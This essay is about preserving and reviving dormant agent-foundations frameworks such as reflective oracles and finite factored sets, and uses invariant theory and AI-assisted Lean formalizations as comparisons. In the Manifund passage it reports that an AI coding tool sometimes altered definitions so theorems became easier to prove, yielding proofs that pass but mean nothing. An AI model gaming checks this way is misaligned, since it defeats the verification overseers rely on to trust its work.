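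Mentions of FairBot are also poor evidence of progress. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem to reprove that FairBot cooperates with itself. A citation count would include this paper, although the result was already more than a decade old.

### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles are a better example of a revival. They address a puzzle about programs that predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power that can read each other's code. If each could predict the other perfectly, whichever was about to lose would switch, so no pair of choices would be stable. If each tried to simulate the other, neither would finish.

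Game theorists usually solve this by letting players randomize, but they treat the players as separate from the rest of the world. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted agents that could treat other agents as an ordinary part of their environment. Emmy faces a similar problem. Fallenstein and Christiano had also worked on the 2014 paper about FairBot.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where *M* may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if the two are equal.

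The last rule avoids the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would fail in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rule allows a random answer in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle meets the conditions for all programs at once.

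An agent with two possible actions can use such an oracle to make a decision. If the expected utilities of the actions are $u_0$ and $u_1$, both between 0 and 1, the agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}.$$

This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. For example, if action 1 has an expected utility of 0.8 and the other action 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle returns yes and the agent takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, meaning none could do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, each chooses heads half the time.

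In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had posed in 1993. Players can learn to predict one another if each starts by giving some probability to the strategies the others actually use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses for players who don't know which strategies in the class the others are using. The class of all computable strategies doesn't meet this requirement, because the best response to that uncertainty is not computable. Strategies that can consult a shared reflective oracle avoid this difficulty.

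Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper *A formal solution to the grain of truth problem* had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, which is about players who always choose what looks best. The 2016 paper had concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in, and who explore by acting on one randomly chosen hypothesis at a time. Given its title, anyone looking for open questions in 2020 could reasonably have thought the problem was solved, so judging whether a framework is finished has to include checking the proofs.

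Wyeth and colleagues provided the missing solution. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, though it can never determine how close they are. A remaining weakness, which they acknowledge, is that all the players have to use the same oracle, and it is hard to see why real agents would.

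The new manuscript is dated September 2024 and appeared in August 2025, eight or nine years after the 2016 paper. Its history of the problem lists no contributions in between, although such a history could easily omit forum posts. Cole Wyeth, of the University of Waterloo, was new to the work and had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. His coauthors were Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Leike and Taylor from the 2016 paper. Taylor had also been one of the three original authors in 2015, and Fallenstein commented on the new manuscript.

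Reflective oracles came back partly because of a problem in Hutter's own research. In 2023, he and several colleagues had proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Their results assumed that the strategies the agent considers include the one it follows, but they had no interesting example of a set of strategies for which this was true. Reflective oracles provide one. This fits the hypothesis that people continue a framework when they need it for their own research.

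Other people soon joined them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles in a theory of how several agents learn about one another. Kusum proved further theorems in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), during a research fellowship with Wyeth as one of two mentors. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data. If every second digit in a sequence repeats the one before it but the remaining digits follow no computable rule, the ordinary form of the method can fail to learn the repetition. Kusum showed that a version with a reflective oracle learns such partial patterns.

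Reflective oracles seem to have been fully revived, with new results on the framework's own questions after a long silence. But the revival doesn't show that newcomers can restart a framework from its papers alone, because two people who already knew the theory took part and a third gave feedback. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had moved on to other things but were still available to help.

### The death and return of invariant theory

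Invariant theory, a major subject in nineteenth-century mathematics, is an older example in which nobody could consult the founders. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when the coordinates change. For instance, replacing $x$ with $x + ty$ in the expression $ax^2 + bxy + cy^2$ changes $b$ and $c$, but $b^2 - 4ac$ keeps its value. Specialists spent decades computing invariants of more complicated expressions, and wanted to know whether a finite list could always generate all the others.

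David Hilbert proved in 1890 that all the invariants of an algebraic form can be built from a finite list, though he didn't at first show how to find the list. In 1893 he wrote that he believed invariant theory had reached its most important general goals, and he moved on to number theory. In a 1966 study of the theory's "death", Charles Fisher put more weight on people than on the usual explanation, which is that Hilbert had finished the subject. A few specialists kept publishing for decades, but they trained too few students who thought of themselves as invariant theorists. Emmy Noether, for example, wrote her dissertation on invariants in 1907 and then made her name in abstract algebra.

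David Mumford revived invariant theory in his 1965 book *Geometric Invariant Theory*, a year before Fisher's study came out. He wanted to build spaces in which each point represents a family of curves or other shapes that differ only by a change of coordinates. Invariants can serve as the coordinates of such a space, but some badly behaved shapes have to be left out. Hilbert's 1893 paper contained a way to recognize them. Mumford was five when Hilbert died, so he had to rely on the written record.

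Seventy-two years after Hilbert's paper, Mumford used the theory to answer a new question in geometry, not to complete the old lists of invariants. This is a borderline case under a strict definition of revival. Later researchers similarly reused the proof behind logical induction without returning to its open questions. Generations of mathematicians also had reason to read anything Hilbert wrote, an advantage that few papers in agent foundations can expect.

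### Sleeping beauties

Bibliometricians use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that attracts little attention for years and then many citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far it fell below the line in between:

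$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ after publication, $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in that year, and $t_m$ is the year with the most citations. A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily from 0 to 10 over ten years scores 0. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 10 in the next year scores 45.

Earlier researchers had used fixed cutoffs and found very few cases of delayed recognition. Anthony van Raan's 2004 study put the rate at about 0.01% of the papers published in a year, according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*. Ke and colleagues found that delayed recognition is more common than that and varies by degree, with no clear line between sleeping beauties and normal papers. They found no way to predict when a neglected paper would gain recognition, according to the announcement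 by Indiana University, where they worked. Work by established scientists can also go unnoticed for decades.

Attention to a dormant paper often comes from another field. Filippo Radicchi, one of the researchers, told ZME Science that for about 80% of the top sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations were interdisciplinary. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes physics papers that became important only after experimental techniques improved. Both patterns suggest that the next person to need a dormant alignment framework may work on something other than alignment, as Mumford did.

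But these figures likely overstate how often anyone resumes the work itself, because they are based on citations. People can start citing a dormant paper in their introductions while every question it left open remains unanswered.

### The missing denominator

Nobody seems to have counted alignment frameworks, so the share of dormant ones that are revived is unknown. Reflective oracles are one clear revival, which would be a rate of 20% if five frameworks had gone dormant and 2% if fifty had.

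The known cases are also a biased sample, because a revival produces papers that cite the old work and explain why it matters, while nobody announces that a framework has disappeared for good. Reflective oracles and invariant theory are easy to find because people came back to them. The measure of sleeping beauties has the same limitation, since a paper can score highly only if it eventually attracts citations. Radicchi, speaking to Nature (2015), guessed that a paper with no citations after ten years would never be cited.

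Van Raan's 0.01% is a share of all papers, so it doesn't give the revival rate for dormant research programs. Most papers never started a research program, and many with few citations contained nothing to revive. The survival rates for abandoned software are properly calculated as a share of abandoned projects, but those were projects that people used every day.

A fairer count would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as all the frameworks in an old research agenda, and check what had happened to each after ten years. The open problems at the end of founding papers are a small substitute. There has been little progress on three of the four questions in the 2016 paper on logical induction, and the new work on FairBot solved none of the five open problems from 2014. These lists are much less encouraging than the revivals, but they may be too pessimistic, because authors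 tend to list their hardest problems, some of which may have no good answer.

Even a careful count of revived frameworks would depend on when it was made. In 1960, invariant theory would have counted as a permanent loss. The oldest frameworks in agent foundations are little more than a decade old, and reflective oracles were dormant for most of that time. Past revival rates may also be a poor guide to future ones, because AI agents can now write most of a 159,000-line formalization in two months. That makes it much easier to return to an old theory, although Duclaux and colleagues still had to decide that this one was worth returning to.

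## What it would take to preserve a framework

Research on reflective oracles resumed while people who already knew the theory could still help. Garrabrant's frameworks are now in the same position. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Gillen would work together at Resolution, the nonprofit Irving founded as Sequent. This gives Garrabrant a publicly known employer again. The team wants to build on the tradition that produced logical induction, Cartesian frames and factored space models. But its example projects are about concepts, trust between agents and the foundations of game theory, so the older frameworks could easily stay as he left them.

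Preserving one would take several measures, because its proofs, definitions, open questions, purpose and judgment are at risk in different ways.

### Formalizing the proofs

Formalization preserves proofs in a form that people can trust without working through them, but not the reasons behind them. A Lean file can define the history of a question in a factored set exactly, and a reader may still have no idea why Garrabrant wanted that definition.

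A mathematician has put a price on such work in an application on Manifund, a website where people raise money for small projects. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* asks for $7,000 for two months or up to $30,000 for six, and names logical induction among the possible subjects. Most of the money is salary, and AI tools account for only $200 of the $3,500 monthly budget in the cheaper version. The work has four steps:

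1. The mathematician writes a short article containing only definitions and statements of theorems.
2. The mathematician translates it into Lean by hand, leaving a placeholder where each proof should go, and adds simple checks that should hold if the definitions are right.
3. AI systems write the proofs in a second file.
4. A program called Comparator checks that the second file proves the same statements as the first.

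The applicant wants people to write the definitions because Claude Code, an AI programming tool, occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Lean doesn't catch this. If an AI system redefined a "trader" in logical induction as someone who never trades, it could easily prove that no trader exploits the market, and Lean would accept the worthless proof.

It takes less work to formalize only the statement of a theorem. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, did this for the classification of finite simple groups, using an axiom that makes every proposition true so that the proofs could be left out. The result proves nothing, but it specifies exactly what the theorem means. A complete formalization of a small result can also be a starting point for more. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, formalized a fairly simple theorem about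 debate and noted that the basic setting was now in place for later theorems.

### The enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups is a much larger example of a proof at risk. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem sorts them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. They announced it as complete in 1983, but filling a gap in it took another 1,221 pages in 2004, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

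In the 1980s Daniel Gorenstein and Richard Lyons, soon joined by Ronald Solomon, began to rewrite the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in one place. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the other experts were growing old. Mathematicians worried that once they died, nobody could find their way around the proof or repair a mistake in it. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reported that the rewriting was still only partly done and that the new version would probably fill ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages.

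Eleven years later, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that the company had formalized the original proof in 24 days. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which worked through a plan with 108 milestones. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books as sources and credits 31 people.

Other projects show how quickly the effort required has changed. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a team that used AI to formalize four theorems needed for the classification, including the Feit–Thompson theorem, which an earlier team had formalized without AI. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

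| What they formalized | Who did it | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem | 15 people | 6 years | not reported |
| Feit–Thompson and three later theorems | 6 people with AI agents | about 7 months | 994,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude, with limited human guidance | 11 days | 13 million |
| The whole classification | 31 people with AI agents | 24 days | 43.1 million |

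A paper's length doesn't reliably predict the size of the job. The classification took about 2,900 lines per page, while the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about 100,000, because its 129 pages rely on so much earlier mathematics. The closest comparison for an alignment framework is Duclaux and colleagues' work on FairBot and similar programs, which took two months and 159,000 lines.

The experts still mattered. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the published proof needed changes. The most serious was in a 1986 argument that relied on a claim with a counterexample. 虎嗅网 reports that Axiom repaired the argument with Lyons and Solomon, using a theory Solomon published in 1976, and proved a new theorem in the process. Formalization will probably keep getting cheaper, which is a reason to wait, but the people who can help when it exposes a mistake may not be available later.

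### Rewriting the exposition

A good exposition records the reasons for definitions and shows which details matter. Its author must know those reasons or be able to ask someone who does. Finite factored sets would benefit from one because the 2021 and 2024 papers use different terms for the same ideas, and only the earlier paper develops the applications to embedded agency. The team that formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem had a similar problem on a larger scale. According to 韩, specialists often left out conditions they expected readers to know, and two classic texts had conflicting definitions.

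The article in the Manifund proposal would not solve this, because it would deliberately leave out intuitions. The effort to rewrite the classification shows how much work the full job can take, though no framework in agent foundations is anywhere near that size. Wache explained the basics of finite factored sets in a single illustrated post.

AI reduces the work of writing. For the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine had Claude Opus 4 read about 100 papers, summarize them and draft each section, then edited the drafts extensively. A similar process could restate Garrabrant's posts and papers in a single vocabulary. It could not recover a reason he never wrote down, and inventing a plausible one would be worse than leaving a gap.

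An organization that has no time for any of this can at least leave its material where people will find it. When RAISE, an AI safety education project, stopped its work, it posted the curriculum of its course on mathematical prerequisites in almost plain text. That takes little effort, but anyone who wants to continue the work has to reconstruct whatever the authors did not explain.

### Problem lists

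A problem list keeps open questions visible to people outside the original group, but it works only if somebody updates it. Critch's *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016) promised updates in response to feedback, but it lists only two problems, both dated 28 November 2016. A reader cannot tell whether anyone has solved them or whether Critch still considers them important.

Levine's Math for AI Safety (MAIS) repository is a newer and much larger attempt. In the announcement, Levine describes more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT generated, organized into eight research agendas. The repository also accepts corrections, solutions, new problems and unpublished manuscripts. According to Levine's survey, Claude Fable 5 produced about 200 pages of problems in one night in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant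 to AI safety, and those that passed became the starting list.

The survey includes eight of these problems, ranging from how long a proof of cooperation must be to why a program trained to collect a coin might learn to move right instead. Many come with a small first case. For the cooperation problem, a newcomer could program two agents that search for proofs in a weak formal system, then record the smallest search limit at which they cooperate. A first case like this is more helpful than the usual sentence about future work at the end of a paper.

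None of the eight problems is about extending logical induction, Cartesian frames or finite factored sets. The full repository may have more on them, but its contents came from an effort to interest mathematicians in AI safety, not from a record of what Garrabrant and his colleagues had left unfinished. An AI system working from their papers also couldn't know which questions they had privately tried and given up on.

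While checking the problem about cooperation, Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Maintaining a list therefore includes rechecking the results it depends on, and AI can do much of that.

People can also state the problems themselves in Lean, as Google DeepMind's formal-conjectures repository does for open problems in mathematics. One of the repository's goals, according to *Scaling the Mathematics Open Problem Benchmark*, is to clarify exactly what the conjectures mean. For AI safety, Levine points to the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, maintained by Mario Brčić, which collects Lean proofs and gives verdicts on proposed solutions to MAIS problems. This approach suits a conjecture about infinite sets much better than a question like "what is an agent?", where most of the work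 is finding the right definition.

### Interviews and a paid overlap

A recorded interview is the easiest way to preserve some of an architect's purpose. Outsiders know that Garrabrant's plans for finite factored sets differed from the published paper because Filan interviewed him. 80,000 Hours has published a long interview with Irving, with a transcript, that could preserve Resolution's plans in the same way. An interview takes the architect a few hours and the interviewer perhaps a few days to prepare and edit.

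However, interviewers can ask only about what they know to ask, and the answers go out of date. Filan interviewed Garrabrant in 2021, before Garrabrant had doubts about factored sets. A second interview a year later would have produced different answers. Architects may also find it hard to explain their judgment in general terms, even if they use it every day.

In a paid overlap, the architect and a successor work together for several months. The successor sees which ideas the architect abandons, how quickly and why, and can practise making the same decisions. Duleba's work with Wentworth shows how much a few hours of explanation can convey. But an overlap may pass the knowledge to only one person, who could also leave, or develop a different intuition and start another program.

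The main cost is salaries, which AI has not made cheaper. Resolution can afford them. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base grant of $108 million, with $52 million more depending on hiring and computing needs. Gillen expects the agent foundations team to recruit more experienced researchers soon and junior researchers later. This would give Garrabrant and his colleagues people to teach. It would also put most of the MIRI team's knowledge in one organization that has, for now, a single funder. MIRI closed its team after changing strategy, which showed how quickly such a group can lose its employer.

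AFFINE's seminars, the next of which is in January, can introduce more people to the field than an apprenticeship can, but they give each person far less time with a framework's architect.

### Whether AI can choose the next question

Axiom's agents had a definite goal and hundreds of papers and books that explained how to reach it. The next step in agent foundations, by contrast, is often to find a definition that makes a confused question precise, and there is no theorem to confirm success. The applicant on Manifund admits that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs.

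Some researchers have tried using AI for this kind of work in 2026. Claude and GPT generated and screened the problems in Levine's repository, including for relevance to AI safety, which requires some judgment of purpose. Demski already finds Claude useful in his research. Gillen says the team joined Resolution partly for the chance to speed up research with AI, but does not know how much it will help. The team has not yet published a case in which an AI system chose a new direction for one of the old frameworks and the framework's architect agreed that the direction was good.

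It would be easy to test whether an AI system can learn some of Garrabrant's judgment. The system could read everything he has published on a framework and propose 50 questions, and his colleagues could add their own. Garrabrant could then rank the questions without knowing which ones came from his colleagues, and explain his rankings. If he often preferred the AI system's questions, that would be evidence that it had learned some of his judgment. If he rejected them all, a successor would still learn more from his explanations than from a general interview, because each explanation would be about a specific choice.

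### The case for keeping theory ready

The argument for keeping theory ready for a period of AI-assisted research comes from the organizer who drafted an open letter against the decision by MIRI (2024) to close its team, and who later helped the team look for a new home. Spelled out, it needs several assumptions:

1. At some point, AI systems will be able to do a great deal of alignment research, while people still have time to use the results.
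2. That period may be short.
3. Researchers will get more out of it if they already have precise questions and ways to judge the answers.
4. Developing these takes years, and depends on people and theories that the field could lose before then.

The third assumption is central to Resolution's plans. Resolution argues that theory allows more of the research to be automated because it gives a better way to decide which directions are promising. In its launch post, it claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". *Can we safely automate alignment research* discusses how people may struggle to evaluate an AI system's research even if it is not trying to deceive them. Good questions also help with this problem. If a researcher asks for a proof of a well-chosen theorem, a computer can check the answer, whereas a researcher who asks an AI system to "solve alignment" has to evaluate the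 whole approach, including its definitions.

Theory could also be useful if this period never comes. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's explanation of a $25,000 grant to an organization that mainly supports basic research, argues that such research may be critical if AI systems built to help with alignment don't work, or if there is more time than expected. The donor treats basic research as insurance, and this argument doesn't depend on the organizer's first two assumptions. Both arguments support preserving some theory, but neither shows that any particular framework should be included.

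### Objections

Money and attention may do more good elsewhere. Gillen, who is paid to work on agent foundations, thinks most technical safety work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. In the discussion of MIRI's decision, one person replied that the goal should be to maximize the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. On this view, a ten-year delay with one useful insight a year gives ten insights, and lengthening the delay by a tenth is as good as speeding up the research by a tenth. Delay without research would produce no insights, which is a reason to fund some research, but the balance depends on which of the two is easier to improve, and nobody has good figures for that.

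Preserving a framework costs little compared with a campaign for a pause. Resolution has a small budget for outside research and shared infrastructure, which might suit a problem list or a library of formal definitions. The more serious sacrifice is the architect's time. If Garrabrant spends a month explaining finite factored sets, he loses a month of looking for whatever should replace them.

Another objection is that a framework may have been abandoned for good reasons. Garrabrant had good reasons to leave Cartesian frames, and anyone who preserved every detail of them would be saving a theory its own architect found inadequate. But a clear account of why he left would still be useful, because it would take him an afternoon to write and could save a newcomer months of work on the same flaw. The objection is a good reason to decide early how much of a framework to keep.

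The hardest objection to answer is that capable AI could rebuild whatever people need. An AI system that can formalize 15,000 pages of group theory might rediscover the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets in an afternoon, given the definitions. This possibility makes preserving proofs less urgent, but the objection is less convincing for definitions and purpose. Axiom's agents followed the existing proof, and the largest repair drew on a 50-year-old theory, so the project shows what AI can do with a rich written record but not whether it could have managed without one.

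AI systems may soon be able to invent new theories of agents, but people would still have to decide whether a new theory was right. They would be better placed to do so if some of them already understood the old attempts and how they failed. One of MIRI's critics similarly wrote that even if the plan was to pause AI and leave alignment to genetically enhanced people, those people should inherit as much relevant work as possible. AI would make preserving the old work unnecessary only if it became good at judging theories as well as producing them, and if people had grounds to trust its judgment. In that case most other alignment research done today would be redundant too.

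### A plan for finite factored sets

Of Garrabrant's three frameworks, finite factored sets would benefit most from preservation now. Mayer and Wache have already renewed work on the mathematics, but the questions about observation, counterfactuals and subagents have received little attention since 2021. Garrabrant can still explain what he hoped to do with them. The plan below needs him, a successor who already knows the mathematics, and someone to formalize the results. The effort figures are estimates in weeks of full-time work.

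| Calendar weeks | Task | Garrabrant | Successor | Formalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Record and edit eight interviews | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5–7 | Write a problem list | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 8–20 | Write a single exposition | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 8–20 | Formalize definitions and main theorems | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 21–46 | Work together on open questions | 5 | 26 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **46** | **13** |

If Garrabrant and the successor each cost $2,500 a week, including overheads, their time would come to $140,000. Three months of formalization at the higher rate in the Manifund proposal would add $15,000, for an estimated total of $155,000. That is less than a third of Eisenstat's 2026 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

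The interviews come first because they depend most on memory. The successor should conduct them and ask Garrabrant what he tried for each application in his 2021 paper, where he got stuck, and what he now doubts. Eisenstat should join at least one, since some of the theory grew out of his ideas.

The successor would give every question on the problem list a status, a record of failed attempts and a small first case. One first case could be restating Garrabrant's definition of observation in the language of the 2024 paper and testing it on counterfactual mugging. The successor would also have Garrabrant rank questions proposed by an AI system at this stage.

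After week 7, they should decide whether to continue. If they conclude that the questions about agents are badly posed, they should publish their reasons and stop. By then they would have done nine weeks of work, at a cost of about $22,500.

If they do continue, the exposition and the formalization should proceed together, so that a definition that causes trouble in Lean can be explained or changed in the text. The formalizer should write the definitions by hand, leave most of the proofs to AI and spend the remaining time on Mayer's theorem for infinite sets. Kumar's earlier work in HOL may help with the finite case.

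In the last six months, Garrabrant would spend about a day a week with the successor. Garrabrant would choose the questions for the first three months. The successor would then choose them, and Garrabrant would comment only once the work had begun. If the successor can find a question that Garrabrant had not thought of and both consider worth answering, the framework no longer depends on Garrabrant alone for its direction.

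The estimate is most likely to be wrong about the successor. Mayer or Wache could start at once, but neither has published on the questions about agents, and they may not want the job. A newcomer might need another three to six months to learn the theory, which would add roughly $30,000 to $65,000.
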